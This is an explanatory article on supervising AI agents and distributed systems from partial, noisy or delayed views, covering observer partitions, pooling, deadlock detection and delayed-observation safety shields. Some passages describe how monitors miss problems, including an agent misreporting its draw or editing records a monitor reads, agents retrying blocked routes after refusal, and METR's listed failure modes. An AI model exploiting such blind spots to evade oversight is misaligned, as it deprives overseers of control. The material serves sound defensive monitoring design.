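# Supervisory monitoring of AI systems with partial, noisy or delayed information

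## Why a wider view can reveal problems that each system misses

In supervisory monitoring, one component, the supervisor, watches other systems while they work and can raise an alarm or step in when something goes wrong. The supervisor may be an ordinary program, another AI model or a person. In current AI, the watched systems are mostly agents, programs that use a language model and tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. Engineers and psychologists studied such arrangements for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production before anyone applied them to language models.

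Detecting a problem and intervening in it are separate jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as the ongoing observation of a system's behaviour against benchmarks such as performance thresholds or legal standards. Intervention is the action taken when monitoring reveals a risk, such as correcting an output, halting a process or retraining the system. A supervisor may detect every problem but have no authority to stop the system, or have that authority but not know when to use it.

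A supervisor's ability to detect problems depends on its view, which is all the input it receives. A view is partial when some relevant activity is missing from it, and coverage is the share of relevant activity that it includes. A view is noisy when some of its reports are wrong, whether through accident or tampering. Reports may also arrive late. The observation delay is the time between an event and the supervisor learning of it, and the response delay is the time between the arrival of the evidence and an intervention taking effect. A supervisor can fail to raise an alarm about a real problem (a miss) or raise one when there is no problem (a false alarm).

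One agent with one log is easy enough to watch by hand. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposal for a common format in which agents report their state, illustrates how quickly monitoring gets harder as agents are added. If every agent in a group of n can contact every other, there are n(n−1)/2 links between them, which is 15 links for 6 agents and 1,225 for 50. On any of those links, one agent may be waiting for another whose state it cannot see. A supervisor over the whole group can have a view that none of the agents has, without being more capable than they are. It may be a much simpler program.

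### Two systems drawing on one supply

Suppose two systems, A and B, share a supply of 10 units, which could be kilowatts, gigabytes of memory or thousands of dollars in an account. Each system may draw any whole number of units up to 6, and its meter shows only its own draw. A designer might set the limits at 6 rather than 5 because the two systems seldom need their maximum at the same time.

Now both draw 6. Each obeys its limit, but together they draw 12 from a supply of 10. A's meter reads 6 whether B is drawing 4, which the supply can cover, or 6, which overdraws it by 2. B is in the same position. Neither system has made an error of reasoning, so a more intelligent or more careful A would not help. A could protect the supply by never drawing more than 4, since B can draw up to 6, but it would then give up a third of its allowance even on days when B draws nothing.

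Adding a supervisor over the two systems does not help if each sends it only "within limit" or "over limit", because these messages leave out the size of the draw. Each draw can take 7 values, from 0 to 6, so there are 49 possible situations. In all 49, the supervisor receives "within limit" from both systems. Three of the 49 are overdrafts: 5 and 6, 6 and 5, and 6 and 6. The supervisor can either stay silent every time and miss all three, or sound the alarm every time and be wrong in the other 46.

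A supervisor that sees only the total can detect the problem without error by sounding the alarm at 11 or 12 and staying silent at 10 or below. But it does not know how much each system drew. A total of 11 may be 5 from A and 6 from B or the reverse, so if the remedy is to cut back whichever system is at its maximum, the supervisor cannot tell which one to cut back. Choosing the right intervention can therefore require more detailed information than detecting the problem.

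### What an observer can tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a single-author preprint from October 2026, gives an exact version of this argument. Its main subject is what a test can certify about a model, given the limits of whoever grades it, but its starting point applies to any observer.

An observer's perception map P assigns to each possible situation s what the observer perceives, P(s). Two situations s and s′ are indistinguishable to the observer when P(s) = P(s′). Grouping indistinguishable situations divides the set of all possible situations into cells, and this division is the observer's partition. A's meter divides the 49 situations into 7 cells of 7 situations, one cell for each reading. The supervisor that receives only "within limit" has a single cell containing all 49. The supervisor that sees the total has 13 cells, one for each total from 0 to 12.

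Mahran's basic lemma is that anything an observer computes from what it perceives is constant on each cell. A verdict f has the form f(s) = g(P(s)), where g is whatever reasoning turns the percept into a verdict. If s and s′ are in the same cell, then P(s) = P(s′), so g receives the same input and f(s) = f(s′). This holds whether g is a simple threshold or the best model in the world.

An observer can answer a yes-or-no question without error only if none of its cells contains both a "yes" situation and a "no" situation. When A draws 6, its cell contains five harmless situations (B drawing 0 to 4) and two overdrafts, so A cannot tell whether there is an overdraft. No cell of the total contains both harmless situations and overdrafts. To show that a proposed supervisor will fail, it is enough to find two situations that require different verdicts but look the same to it.

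The supervisor sees the total but misses some details that A can see. A can tell whether it drew 6 or 4, while a supervisor that sees only a total of 10 cannot tell which system drew the 6. Mahran calls such partitions incomparable and expects them to be the usual case. A wider view in this sense may well be less detailed, provided it still distinguishes trouble from normal running.

Mahran represents the pooled view of several observers as the join of their partitions. Two situations share a cell of the join exactly when they share a cell of every observer's partition, so the group can tell two situations apart if and only if at least one observer can. By Mahran's criterion, an added monitor increases what the group can tell apart if and only if it separates some pair of situations that the existing pooled view does not, regardless of how many monitors there are.

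One of Mahran's examples shows that the most useful monitor to add can be one that is worse on its own. A judge grades worked solutions by reading only the final answer, a digit from 0 to 9. Each solution's reasoning is either valid or flawed, so there are 20 kinds of solution, but the judge can sort them into only 10 cells, each containing one valid kind and one flawed kind. Adding more judges that read only the answer doesn't help, no matter how many there are. An observer that reads only the reasoning has just 2 cells, so it makes coarser distinctions than the judge, but together they can distinguish all 20 kinds.

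The criterion covers separation in general, but a supervisor's designer will want to know whether a new monitor splits a cell that mixes problems with normal running. A monitor may separate thousands of pairs without doing this, if the two members of each pair require the same verdict. Even a sufficient view does not guarantee a correct verdict, since the supervisor may have the total and still fail to compare it with 10. Mahran makes the parallel point that a model under test must draw a distinction to be competent at a task that depends on it, but that drawing the distinction is not enough.

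### Pooling what exists and sensing something new

By this criterion, the value of a gauge on the shared supply depends on what information the supervisor already has. If it has only the two "within limit" messages, the gauge lets it distinguish 6 and 4 from 6 and 6, and the gain is large. If it already receives both meter readings, the pooled view has 49 cells, one for each situation. The gauge then adds nothing, because the supervisor can find the total by adding the two readings, which nobody had done before.

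A supervisor's advantage can come from pooling observations that the separate systems already hold, or from a new sensor that registers something none of them could. For example, if both meters read 5 and the supply also leaks 1 unit, the supervisor can't detect the overdraft from the meter readings alone, so the gauge is worth installing. The distinction matters in practice because pooling requires access and communication, while a new sensor has to be built.

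Theorists of distributed computing worked out the idea of pooling about forty years ago. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know it. If one member knows that p is true and another knows that p implies q, the group has distributed knowledge of q, even if neither member knows q. A and B have distributed knowledge of the overdraft in this sense at 6 and 6. Halpern and Moses describe detecting deadlock, in which processes are stuck waiting for one another, as converting distributed knowledge into knowledge that a particular member has, and the conversion requires no new observation.

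Pooling information lets systems rule out possibilities that one of them could not rule out alone. In an example from *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015), Alice can rule out one state of affairs and Betty can rule out another. After they talk, only the states that both had considered possible remain. In the supply example, A and B both read 6, which leaves each with a different list of seven possibilities. The lists share one entry, so only that possibility remains after pooling.

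A monitoring system can appear to pool its observers' information without doing so. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on checking running systems against a specification, gives a small example. In its first step, a system emits a signal that only observer 1 can see, emits a signal that only observer 2 can see, or suffers a fault that neither can see. After that it is silent forever. Observer 1 sees nothing when the fault occurs, but it also sees nothing when the signal goes to observer 2, so it can never be sure of a fault. The same is true of observer 2. A common design raises the alarm as soon as any local monitor is certain, so in this example it never raises the alarm. It follows from the definitions, however, that anyone who compares the two records can identify the fault at once, because both are blank only if the fault occurred.

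Combining verdicts is weaker than combining observations. However, Bollig gives a variant in which both observers receive their signals whether or not the fault occurs. Pooling their observations doesn't help in that case, because the combined record looks the same with and without the fault, and only a new sensor could help.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure of this type in a customer-service operation with AI agents in three departments, each with its own monitoring. General support escalates 13% of cases to technical specialists, against a usual 12%. The specialists escalate 19%, against 18%, and account management sends 24% for a manager's approval, against 25%. Every dashboard looks normal, but some customers with mixed technical and billing problems are being passed in a circle between the departments. Agents handle such a case five times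 over 23 minutes, when it should take 7. The scenario appears to be a constructed illustration rather than a measurement, but its structure is realistic. To detect the problem, a supervisor needs the case records matched by customer, because the three percentages don't show which customer went where.

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) reports evidence from a real system that extracts data from business documents. Monitors that looked within each run found that one stage was applying an invoice template to every document regardless of type. They produced 45.7 findings per run, whether or not errors had been planted. A monitor of the overall structure found that documents were disappearing between the intake and processing stages, and it reported this exactly once in every run. A missing document may not look like a fault from inside either stage, because the first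 has sent it on and the second has handled everything it received. The experiment is also evidence against replacing narrow monitors with a wide one, because the structural monitor's output was no substitute for the detail from within each run.

Sometimes the observations exist but no one can pool them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "population-scale monitoring gap" for cases where an organisation sees all of its own agents but not the wider pattern across organisations. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, made a similar point to The Indian Express about agents from different companies that negotiate with each other. Even within one company, a problem can be visible only when the agents are viewed as a group. Some 700 of OpenAI's agents joined in a breach in July 2026 and, in Arora's account, none looked suspicious individually.

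The same argument applies to one system working over a long period. The arithmetic is the same if a single system makes A's draw on Monday and B's on Tuesday, from a supply that has to last both days. A check that looks at one step at a time passes each day's draw, but a supervisor that keeps Monday's figure catches the overdraft on Tuesday. Arora says the behaviours that current monitors tend to miss include slow, persistent attempts, none of them dramatic on its own. His example of a warning sign is an agent that meets a refusal and then tries another route. Each step is routine, but the sequence deserves attention. Some monitors therefore now read an agent's trajectory, the full sequence of its reasoning, actions and results on a task. In medicine, Gaube and colleagues describe a similar division of labour, in which a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient and a safety officer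 looks for drift across many.

### When the report is out of date

So far the supervisor has received the total immediately. Now suppose it arrives *k* steps late, and the true total can change by at most 1 unit per step. If the supervisor receives a report of *r*, the total was exactly *r* when measured, but it may now be anything from *r* − *k* to *r* + *k*, within the possible range of 0 to 12.

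The supervisor can be certain that the supply is sufficient only if *r* + *k* is at most 10, and certain of an overdraft only if *r* − *k* is at least 11. It cannot decide between the two if the report is anywhere from 11 − *k* to 10 + *k*.

| Age of the report, *k* | Supply certainly sufficient | Undecidable | Overdraft certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | reports of 0 to 10 | none | 11 and 12 |
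| 1 step | 0 to 9 | 10 and 11 | 12 |
| 3 steps | 0 to 7 | 8 to 12 | none |

The last row is worse than the width of the band suggests. When reports are three steps old, the supervisor can be certain that an overdraft was happening three steps ago, but never that one is happening now. That would require a report of 14, and the two systems together cannot draw more than 12.

Mahran's lemma covers this case if each situation includes two numbers, the total *k* steps ago and the total now. The supervisor sees only the first, so each of its cells contains every present total that could have followed. A report is undecidable when its cell contains present totals on both sides of the line. Keeping older reports does not help in this example, because the newest report already gives the total *k* steps ago and the supervisor has seen nothing since. Older reports would help if the total had some momentum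 or daily rhythm from which the supervisor could extrapolate.

Inside the band, a supervisor must risk either missing an overdraft or raising a false alarm. With *k* = 3, a supervisor that must never miss an overdraft has to raise the alarm at a report of 8, even though 2 units were still free at the time of measurement, and many of its alarms will be false. A supervisor that must never raise a false alarm about the present will never raise one. Bollig's notes allow a third verdict besides "true" and "false", a question mark for cases in which the observations so far are compatible with both. This is more accurate, but whoever has to act on the question mark must then choose which error to risk.

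Bollig also sets a deadline for detection. A system is diagnosable with delay D if the observer always learns of a hidden fault within D steps of its occurrence. This fails exactly when there are two possible runs, one with a fault at some step and the other still fault-free D steps later, that produce the same observations up to that point. As before, the two situations look alike but call for different verdicts, though here they are whole runs rather than single moments. If no such pair exists, there is a monitor that detects every fault within D steps and never raises a false alarm.

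Some small systems in the notes each give off a steady signal until a fault occurs. In one, the signal changes two steps after the fault, so the observer can always detect the fault by then. In another, the signal never changes and the fault stays hidden. In a third, the signal always changes eventually, but there is no limit on how long it may take, so a supervisor can't rely on it to reveal the fault before the damage is done. All these guarantees assume a model of how the system can behave, and nobody has a comparably precise model for an agent built on a language model.

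The response delay adds to the reporting delay. Suppose the report is one step old and a command to cut back takes two more steps to have an effect. By then the total may be 3 units above the report, so a supervisor that wants to prevent every overdraft has to act when the report shows 8, as in the last row of the table. Better detection would not shorten the two steps that the command takes.

Control theorists treat observation delays and command delays separately for this reason. *A New Approach for Verification of Delay Coobservability of Discrete-Event Systems* (2021) considers several local supervisors, each with one upper bound on how many further events can happen before an observation reaches it and another for the commands it sends. Whenever the specification requires blocking an event, at least one supervisor must be able both to block it and to distinguish the current history,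 despite the observation delay, from every history after which that event is allowed. *Overview of Networked Supervisory Control with Imperfect Communication Channels* (2020) adds that even a supervisor that can block every event may be unable to hold a system to its specification if its commands can arrive late or get lost.

### Wrong reports, and reports that nobody acts on

Errors in a report have much the same effect as age. A fresh total that may be off by 1 unit in either direction leaves the same undecidable band as an accurate total that is one step old. The two effects add up, so a report that is one step old and may be off by 1 unit is as bad as an accurate report that is two steps old. *Overview of Networked Supervisory Control* describes the general case. On a channel with losses and delays, one history can produce a set of possible observations, so a supervisor can reliably distinguish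 two histories only if their sets do not overlap.

Unlike delay, random error can be reduced by adding more gauges, provided their errors are independent. Mahran's criterion for added monitors does not capture this benefit. It assumes exact partitions, under which a second copy of a gauge draws the same distinctions as the first and so adds nothing. Mahran acknowledges that the criterion leaves out any benefit from averaging the votes of repeated judges. One could count the random error as part of the situation, as Mahran does with the random seed of a language model, but then almost any additional noisy gauge would pass the test and the criterion would exclude little. David Blackwell's older theory, which Mahran cites, handles noise better. It holds that one observation is at least as informative as another, for every possible decision, exactly when one could produce the second from the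 first by adding noise.

Averaging does not remove errors introduced deliberately through tampering. Arora calls it a real weak point when a monitor reads records that the watched system can edit. The gauge on the shared supply can reveal such tampering. Suppose that A draws 6 but reports 4, while B truthfully reports 6. The reports add up to 10 and all seems well, but the gauge reads 12. Mahran proves more generally that, if the supervisor checks the channels against one another and the other channels remain accurate, a system that controls one channel can use it to hide only those distinctions that all of them miss. When systems might misreport, the most valuable instrument may therefore be one that would be redundant if every report were honest.

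The theory also excludes memory by assumption, so an observer's response depends only on what it perceives at that moment, and it ignores whatever might happen to a message between sender and receiver. It accounts for time only if the situations are defined to include it, as with the delayed total above. The paper is a single-author preprint, so its predictions about particular AI models deserve some caution until others have tested them. The part used here is more secure, because the lemma has a one-line proof and the join is, as Mahran says, what logicians already call distributed knowledge. The bigger obstacle in practice is that no one can list which situations a language model fails to tell apart when it acts as a monitor, although the partitions are obvious for two meters and a gauge.

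A supervisor may also have all the information it needs in view and fail to notice it. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer looks for cues and accumulates evidence until it justifies stepping in. They write that monitoring gets worse when cues are "hidden, delayed, or fragmented across systems". These conditions closely match the supply example, where a leak is hidden, an old total is delayed and two separate meter readings are fragmented. All three concern whether the information is available. Gaube and colleagues add that the overseer must also detect the cue, which a poor interface or hours of passive watching can prevent, and interpret it correctly. A person with A's reading on one screen and B's on another has the information for a pooled view, but still has to look at both readings and add them.

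Their framework is conceptual. They tried it as a planning template in four fields but did not measure whether it improved oversight. In the hiring case, two people were formally responsible for oversight, and filling in the template exposed a risk that each would leave the job to the other. Adding a second monitor can therefore reduce detection, even when the two have more information between them than one would alone.

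METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has listed ways that a monitor reviewing an agent's actions one by one can fail, according to The Indian Express. An action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, or reach it and go undetected. The monitor may also flag the action correctly, pause the agent and refer the case to a human reviewer, who wrongly clears it.

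## Detecting deadlock across computers from out-of-date reports

Distributed databases make a good first case because computer scientists have proved both what a supervisor gains in detecting deadlock by observing several computers together and what it loses when their reports arrive late.

A database runs many transactions at once. A transaction, such as a transfer between two bank accounts, is one run of a program that reads or changes shared data. To keep transactions from interfering with each other, the database makes each one lock an item before using it, and a transaction must wait if another already holds the lock. A group of transactions is deadlocked when each is waiting for another in the group, so none can continue unless something outside the group intervenes.

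*Two Phase Locking*, a chapter of a 1987 textbook by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, describes the usual tool for finding deadlocks, the wait-for graph. The graph has a node for each transaction and an arrow from T1 to T2 whenever T1 is waiting for T2 to release a lock. If the arrows form a cycle, every transaction on it is in effect waiting for itself. On a single computer, the program that grants locks can add and delete arrows as waits begin and end, and search the graph for cycles.

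### A cycle split between two sites

Suppose the database is spread over two sites, with item x at site 1 and item y at site 2. T2 runs at site 1 and holds the lock on x, while T1 runs at site 2 and holds the lock on y. When T1 requests x, site 1 adds the arrow T1 → T2 to its graph. When T2 requests y, site 2 adds T2 → T1 to its own. Neither graph has a cycle, but the combined graph does, and both transactions will wait forever.

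Site 1's graph would look the same if T2 were only waiting for a third transaction that was about to finish, so the site can't distinguish the deadlock from an ordinary delay. As with the two meters on a shared supply, the sites together have all the necessary information, and a supervisor only has to combine it.

A site can also use a timeout to guess which transactions are deadlocked, aborting any that have waited longer than a set limit. A short limit aborts many transactions that were only waiting for a slow one, while a long limit leaves real deadlocks in place. According to *Two Phase Locking*, setting the limit is tricky but manageable, and several commercial products relied on timeouts. A false alarm wastes time but doesn't corrupt the data, because the database undoes the aborted transaction's changes.

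The alternative to guessing is a central detector, a program that maintains the combined graph of waits from all sites and looks for cycles. Each site reports to it when a wait starts or ends.

### A cycle that never existed

The central detector can raise a false alarm even if every report it receives was true when the site sent it. In an example with the same two sites, T2 holds x and T1 holds y.

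1. T1 asks for x and has to wait for T2. Site 1 reports the wait, and the detector adds T1 → T2.
2. T2 finishes with x and releases it. T1 gets the lock, and site 1 sends a report that the wait is over. This report is slow to arrive.
3. T2 asks for y, which T1 still holds, and has to wait. Site 2 reports this wait.
4. Site 2's report arrives first. The detector adds T2 → T1 while T1 → T2 is still in its graph, and finds a cycle.

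T1 had stopped waiting before T2 started waiting, so there was never a deadlock. T1 has everything it needs and will soon release y. But the detector may already have aborted one of the two transactions. Database researchers call a falsely detected deadlock like this one a phantom deadlock.

Lecture slides by Krzyzanowski (2023) illustrate the problem with a similar race between a release message and a wait message. Earlier slides (Krzyzanowski, 2017) list two remedies. The system can impose a single order on events at all sites, or the detector can query each process for outstanding release messages. Querying only after finding a cycle adds little traffic but delays the response to every real deadlock.

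Many databases prevent this sequence of events by using two-phase locking, under which a transaction that has released any lock may not obtain another. T2 released x in step 2, so it could not lock y in step 3. The rule is meant to make conflicting operations of any two transactions happen in a consistent order, but it also helps prevent phantom deadlocks. Knapp, in *Deadlock Detection in Distributed Databases* (1987), cites the same textbook for the result that, under two-phase locking, a phantom deadlock can occur only if some transaction aborts spontaneously.

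To see why, suppose that the detector's graph shows a cycle with at least one out-of-date arrow, and let T1 → T2 be the first that went out of date. Without aborts, this happens only when T2 releases a lock. But T2 is also on the cycle, so it had to wait for a lock itself, and under the two-phase rule it could not release any lock until it had obtained that one. T2's own arrow must therefore have gone out of date earlier, which contradicts the assumption that T1 → T2 was first. So every arrow on the cycle is still accurate, and the deadlock is real.

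This argument fails if a transaction aborts spontaneously, because the cancelled transaction releases its locks without obtaining the one it was waiting for. Knapp adds that when such aborts are possible, no detection scheme can guarantee that every deadlock it reports is genuine. The detector's reliability therefore depends partly on how the watched transactions behave, and relaxing the locking rule to make the database faster would remove the guarantee.

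### Old information and inconsistent information

Old information alone would not have caused the phantom deadlock. If every report had taken exactly five seconds to arrive, the detector's graph would always have given a consistent picture of the system as it was five seconds earlier. Any cycle in the graph would have been real, and would normally still exist because deadlocks do not go away by themselves.

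In the phantom case, the detector combined site 1 as it was before the release with site 2 as it was after the new request. Each arrow was accurate at some moment, but the two were never accurate at the same time. Reports that are old but consistent with each other only delay the detection of a deadlock, while inconsistent reports can cause the detector to report a deadlock that never happened.

This is why *Two Phase Locking* can recommend searching for cycles less often when deadlocks are rare. The database does less work and still finds every deadlock, but in the meantime the deadlocked transactions keep their locks and other transactions queue behind them.

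*Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) shows how easily an inconsistent picture arises, using two processes, p and q, that pass a single token back and forth. If an observer records p while p has the token, then records the channel to q while the token is in transit, the combined record shows two tokens. If the observer records the channel just before p sends the token and records p just after, the combined record shows none. A supervisor watching for a lost token would then raise a false alarm, although each part of its record was correct when it was made.

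### How to record a consistent state

The two processes could avoid this by recording everything at the same instant, but that requires a common clock, which Chandy and Lamport assume they do not have. Freezing the whole system during the recording would also work, and several early deadlock detectors depended on it. The snapshot algorithm needs neither a common clock nor a freeze. It assumes that every message arrives intact after some finite delay, and that messages on the same channel arrive in the order they were sent.

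Any process can start a snapshot. It records its own state and then sends a special message, called a marker, on each of its outgoing channels before sending anything else on them. What a process does when a marker arrives depends on whether it has already recorded its state:

- If it has not, it records its state at once, records the marker's channel as empty, and sends markers on all its own outgoing channels.
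- If it has, it records the channel as containing whatever messages arrived on it after the process recorded its state and before the marker.

The snapshot is complete when a marker has arrived on every channel, and the processes can then send their records to whoever needs them. The markers do not interfere with the system's ordinary work.

In the phantom sequence, the snapshot never contains both T1 → T2 and T2 → T1, however slow the messages are. T2 runs at site 1, so its request for y travels from site 1 to site 2. If site 1 records its state before T2 releases x, the snapshot includes T1 → T2. In that case, site 1 also sends its marker ahead of the request, so site 2 records its state before the request arrives, and the snapshot doesn't include T2 → T1. If site 1 records its state after the release, the snapshot doesn't include T1 → T2.

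Chandy and Lamport prove that the system could have reached the recorded state from the state it was in when the snapshot began, and could have gone from there to the state it was in when the snapshot ended. The recorded state itself may never have occurred. In one of their examples, p and q each send the other a message, and p sends first, but the snapshot shows q's message in transit and p's not yet sent.

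The proof rearranges the actual sequence of events. An event is early if it happened before its process recorded its state, and late otherwise. Sometimes a late event in one process comes just before an early event in another. A message sent in the late event can't have been received in the early one, because a marker would have arrived ahead of it and made the receiving process record its state first. Neither event affects the other, so swapping them leaves the outcome unchanged. Repeated swaps put all the early events before all the late ones, and the state between the two groups is the recorded one.

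This is enough to detect any stable property, which Chandy and Lamport define as one that, once true, stays true in every state the system can reach afterwards. Their examples are deadlock, the end of a computation and the loss of all tokens. If the property holds in the recorded state, it also holds when the snapshot ends, because the system can reach that state from the recorded one. If it does not hold in the recorded state, it cannot have held when the snapshot began.

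A "yes" therefore means that a deadlock exists at the end of the snapshot, while a "no" means only that none existed at the start, and one may have formed since. A supervisor that takes snapshots repeatedly will detect it in the next one, so the observation delay leads to late detection but never to a false alarm or a permanent miss.

Chandy and Lamport acknowledge that deadlock is stable only while nobody intervenes. Once a supervisor has aborted a transaction to break a deadlock, a snapshot taken before then no longer justifies aborting another. They therefore treat each phase of the computation separately, so that "phase 5 has ended" remains true even after phase 6 begins.

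The guarantee does not hold for passing conditions, which can become false again. An overdraft on a shared supply might begin and end between two snapshots, and the supervisor would miss it. A snapshot may also show a passing condition that never occurred, as with the message that q seemed to send first. More frequent snapshots reduce misses, but no finite rate will catch every brief condition. A supervisor that has to catch them all needs a record of events as well as snapshots.

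### Finding the cycle without a central detector

The algorithm in *Distributed Deadlock Detection* (Chandy, Misra and Haas, 1983) pools information across sites without any site ever having the whole graph. To check for a possible deadlock, a site sends short messages, called probes, that follow the waits from one process to the next.

Each probe carries three labels, (i, j, k). Process i is the one that may be deadlocked, j is the process whose wait the probe is following, and k is the process that j is waiting for. If k is running, its site discards the probe. If k is also waiting, the site records that i depends on k and sends a further probe for each process that k is waiting for, unless it has already done so for i. A probe that comes back to i has followed a cycle of waits, so i's site declares i deadlocked.

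Finding the deadlock between T1 and T2 takes two probes. Site 1 starts a search on behalf of T1, which is waiting there for T2. T2's outstanding request is at site 2, so site 1 sends a probe there. Site 2 finds that T2 is waiting for T1. T1's outstanding request is at site 1, so site 2 sends a probe back there.

In the phantom sequence, site 2 might start a search for T2 before learning that T1 has obtained x. It would send a probe to site 1, which would discard the probe because it has already granted the lock. Each site checks probes against its records of its own locks, which a slow network cannot make out of date.

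Chandy and colleagues show that their algorithm detects every true deadlock and reports no false ones. They refer readers to Chandy and Misra's *A Distributed Algorithm for Detecting Resource Deadlocks in Distributed Systems* (1982) for the detailed proofs. Knapp found a counterexample to one version of the algorithm from the 1982 paper. In his example, a site sends no probes even though one of its transactions is deadlocked. He considers the 1983 version correct.

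Such errors were common. Knapp lists several algorithms that had been "proved" correct but missed real deadlocks or reported phantoms, and he attributes many of the failures to a poor understanding of consistent states at the time. One of these algorithms was Ron Obermarck's path-pushing method, in which sites send each other pieces of their graphs until one site has a complete cycle. The sites record these pieces at different moments, so the method can report a phantom, just as a central detector can.

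With probes, local components can sometimes find a global fault without a central supervisor. This approach suits wait-for cycles because each site only needs to know locally what a given process is waiting for to determine where the next probe should go. Every permanently idle process has to pass probes on, even if it has failed or aborted, and something else has to detect the failures that prevent this. The search may also fail if a process has the wrong list of the processes it is waiting for.

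The cycle test also assumes that a transaction needs everything it has requested. If the database keeps several copies of an item, a transaction may need only one of them. It can then be on a cycle and still continue if a transaction outside the cycle is about to release another copy. A supervisor using the cycle test would therefore raise false alarms even with a perfect, up-to-date view of the graph. Chandy and colleagues handle this case with queries and replies. A waiting process sends queries to all the processes that could release it, and they pass the queries on. A process answers the query that first reached it only if it has been idle ever since and has received answers to all its own queries. If the process that started the search receives answers to all its queries, it is deadlocked.

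### What each method costs

The methods' message counts are easiest to compare for N sites that each run one process and are all directly connected. If one site collects the reports, each round takes N − 1 messages. A snapshot adds a marker on each of the N(N − 1) one-way channels. A single probe search sends at most one probe per channel. For path pushing, the count depends on how many sites are involved in the deadlock.

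| Method | Messages | Size of each message | Phantoms without spontaneous aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to a central detector | N − 1 per round | A site's whole graph | Possible unless the locking rules exclude them |
| Snapshot with a central collector | N(N − 1) markers and N − 1 reports | Short markers, long reports | None |
| Obermarck's path pushing | At most s(s − 1)/2 | Grows with s | Possible |
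| Probes | At most N(N − 1) per search | Short and fixed | None |

With 10 sites, a round of central reports takes 9 messages, a snapshot takes 99, and a probe search takes at most 90. Probe searches usually need fewer messages than this worst case. Chandy and colleagues point out that if each process waits for at most k others, a search needs no more than kN probes. Knapp cites theory and measurements suggesting that over 90% of cycles in typical applications involve only two transactions. The sites involved can find such a cycle by communicating directly, whereas a central detector has to assemble the graph of the whole system. A central detector can also become a bottleneck, and if it fails, detection stops until a replacement has up-to-date information.

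However, many processes may start searches at once. Chandy and colleagues therefore suggest that a process wait for a time T before starting a search. If T is well chosen, most waits will end on their own before then. A longer T reduces the number of messages but adds directly to the time it takes to detect a real deadlock.

Breaking the deadlock requires aborting a transaction, known as the victim. *Two Phase Locking* recommends choosing the transaction that is least disruptive to abort, judging by the work already done, the effort of undoing it, the work remaining and the number of cycles the abort would break. The choice should also account for earlier aborts, so that the same transaction is not the victim every time. Of these factors, the wait-for graph shows only the number of cycles.

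When detection is decentralised, several sites may discover the same cycle and abort different victims when one would have been enough. Knapp describes an algorithm by Mitchell and Merritt that avoids this for transactions that wait for one item at a time. Each process has a number, and larger numbers are passed from each process to those waiting for it, until one returns to the process it came from. Only one process on the cycle can detect the deadlock this way, and it can break the deadlock by aborting itself.

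## A safety shield that acts on delayed observations

A deadlock detector can be late, because a deadlock stays in place until something breaks it. But a supervisor that has to prevent a car crash must step in while the car can still avoid it, and must step in earlier if its information is old.

A shield is a supervisor that checks each action an agent proposes and blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a forbidden state. The shield needs only the proposed action from the agent, so the agent can be a neural network that nobody fully understands. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, while a post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one.

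Ordinary shields are designed for observations that show the current state of the world. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) designed shields for delayed observations and tested them in a driving simulator. Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), explains the theory in more detail.

### Computing a shield by solving a game

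The designer first writes a model of the agent and its surroundings as a game between two players. The surroundings make a move, such as a pedestrian stepping forward or another car braking, and then the agent acts. The model lists every possible state and the state that follows from each pair of moves. The agent loses if the game ever reaches a state the designer has forbidden. The model treats pedestrians as opponents, even though real ones aren't trying to cause a collision, so that a winning strategy keeps the agent safe whatever they do.

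The algorithm first removes the forbidden states. It then removes any state in which the surroundings can make a move that leaves the agent with no action leading to a remaining state, and repeats this step until no more states can be removed. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows an action only if it keeps the game inside this region.

A state can lie outside the winning region long before anything goes wrong. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can slow by at most 2 metres per second each second needs 100 metres to stop. If a wall is 50 metres ahead, no action can prevent a crash. The shield has to start braking at least 50 metres earlier.

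Within the model, this shield also interferes as little as possible. Cano Córdoba proves that every correct shield must overrule an agent wherever this one does. It still blocks some actions that would have been harmless. In one of the thesis's examples, an action leads to a state from which the surroundings can force a violation but may not. An earlier definition of minimal interference would have required a shield to allow the action whenever the surroundings then made the harmless move. That move can't be known in advance, so a correct shield must always block the action.

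### What a delay hides from the shield

Now suppose that each observation arrives δ steps late. Cano Córdoba defines a delayed-observation agent by what its choices can depend on. Take any two histories that contain the same actions and differ, if at all, only in the last δ observations. The agent must make the same choice after both. If π is the agent's policy and τ is the earlier part of the history, then

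π(τ, o₁, a₁, …, a_{δ−1}, o_δ) = π(τ, o₁′, a₁, …, a_{δ−1}, o_δ′)

for all observations o₁, …, o_δ and o₁′, …, o_δ′. In Mahran's terms, the two histories are in the same cell, so the agent cannot respond to them differently. The same restriction applies to a shield that works with delayed observations.

The actions a₁ to a_{δ−1} are the same on both sides because the agent's own past actions are always known. The shield can therefore work out which states are compatible with the last observation and the actions since then. It must allow only actions that are safe in all of these states, because the environment could be in any one of them and the shield cannot determine which.

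A small example in the thesis shows why the shield needs to remember those actions. The agent has two actions, *a* and *b*, and its observation is one step old. If its last action was *a*, it may now be in a state where *b* is unsafe, so it has to choose *a* again, and likewise it has to follow *b* with *b*. A shield that remembers the last action can always find a safe one, but a shield that doesn't cannot rule out danger from either. In general, if any strategy can keep the agent safe under a delay of δ steps, then so can one that uses only the latest available observation and the last δ actions.

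Cano Córdoba and colleagues compute the delayed shield with an algorithm by Chen and colleagues, which increases the delay one step at a time. The algorithm starts from an observed state and the queue of actions taken since. The oldest action could have led to several states, depending on how the surroundings moved. The shield for the next shorter delay already lists the allowed actions for each of these states, and the new shield allows only the actions on every list.

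The game can grow exponentially with the delay, because the algorithm needs a separate entry for every possible queue of actions. With three available actions and a delay of three steps, each observed state has 27 queues. To limit this growth, the algorithm discards states that are lost under a short delay, because they are also lost under longer ones.

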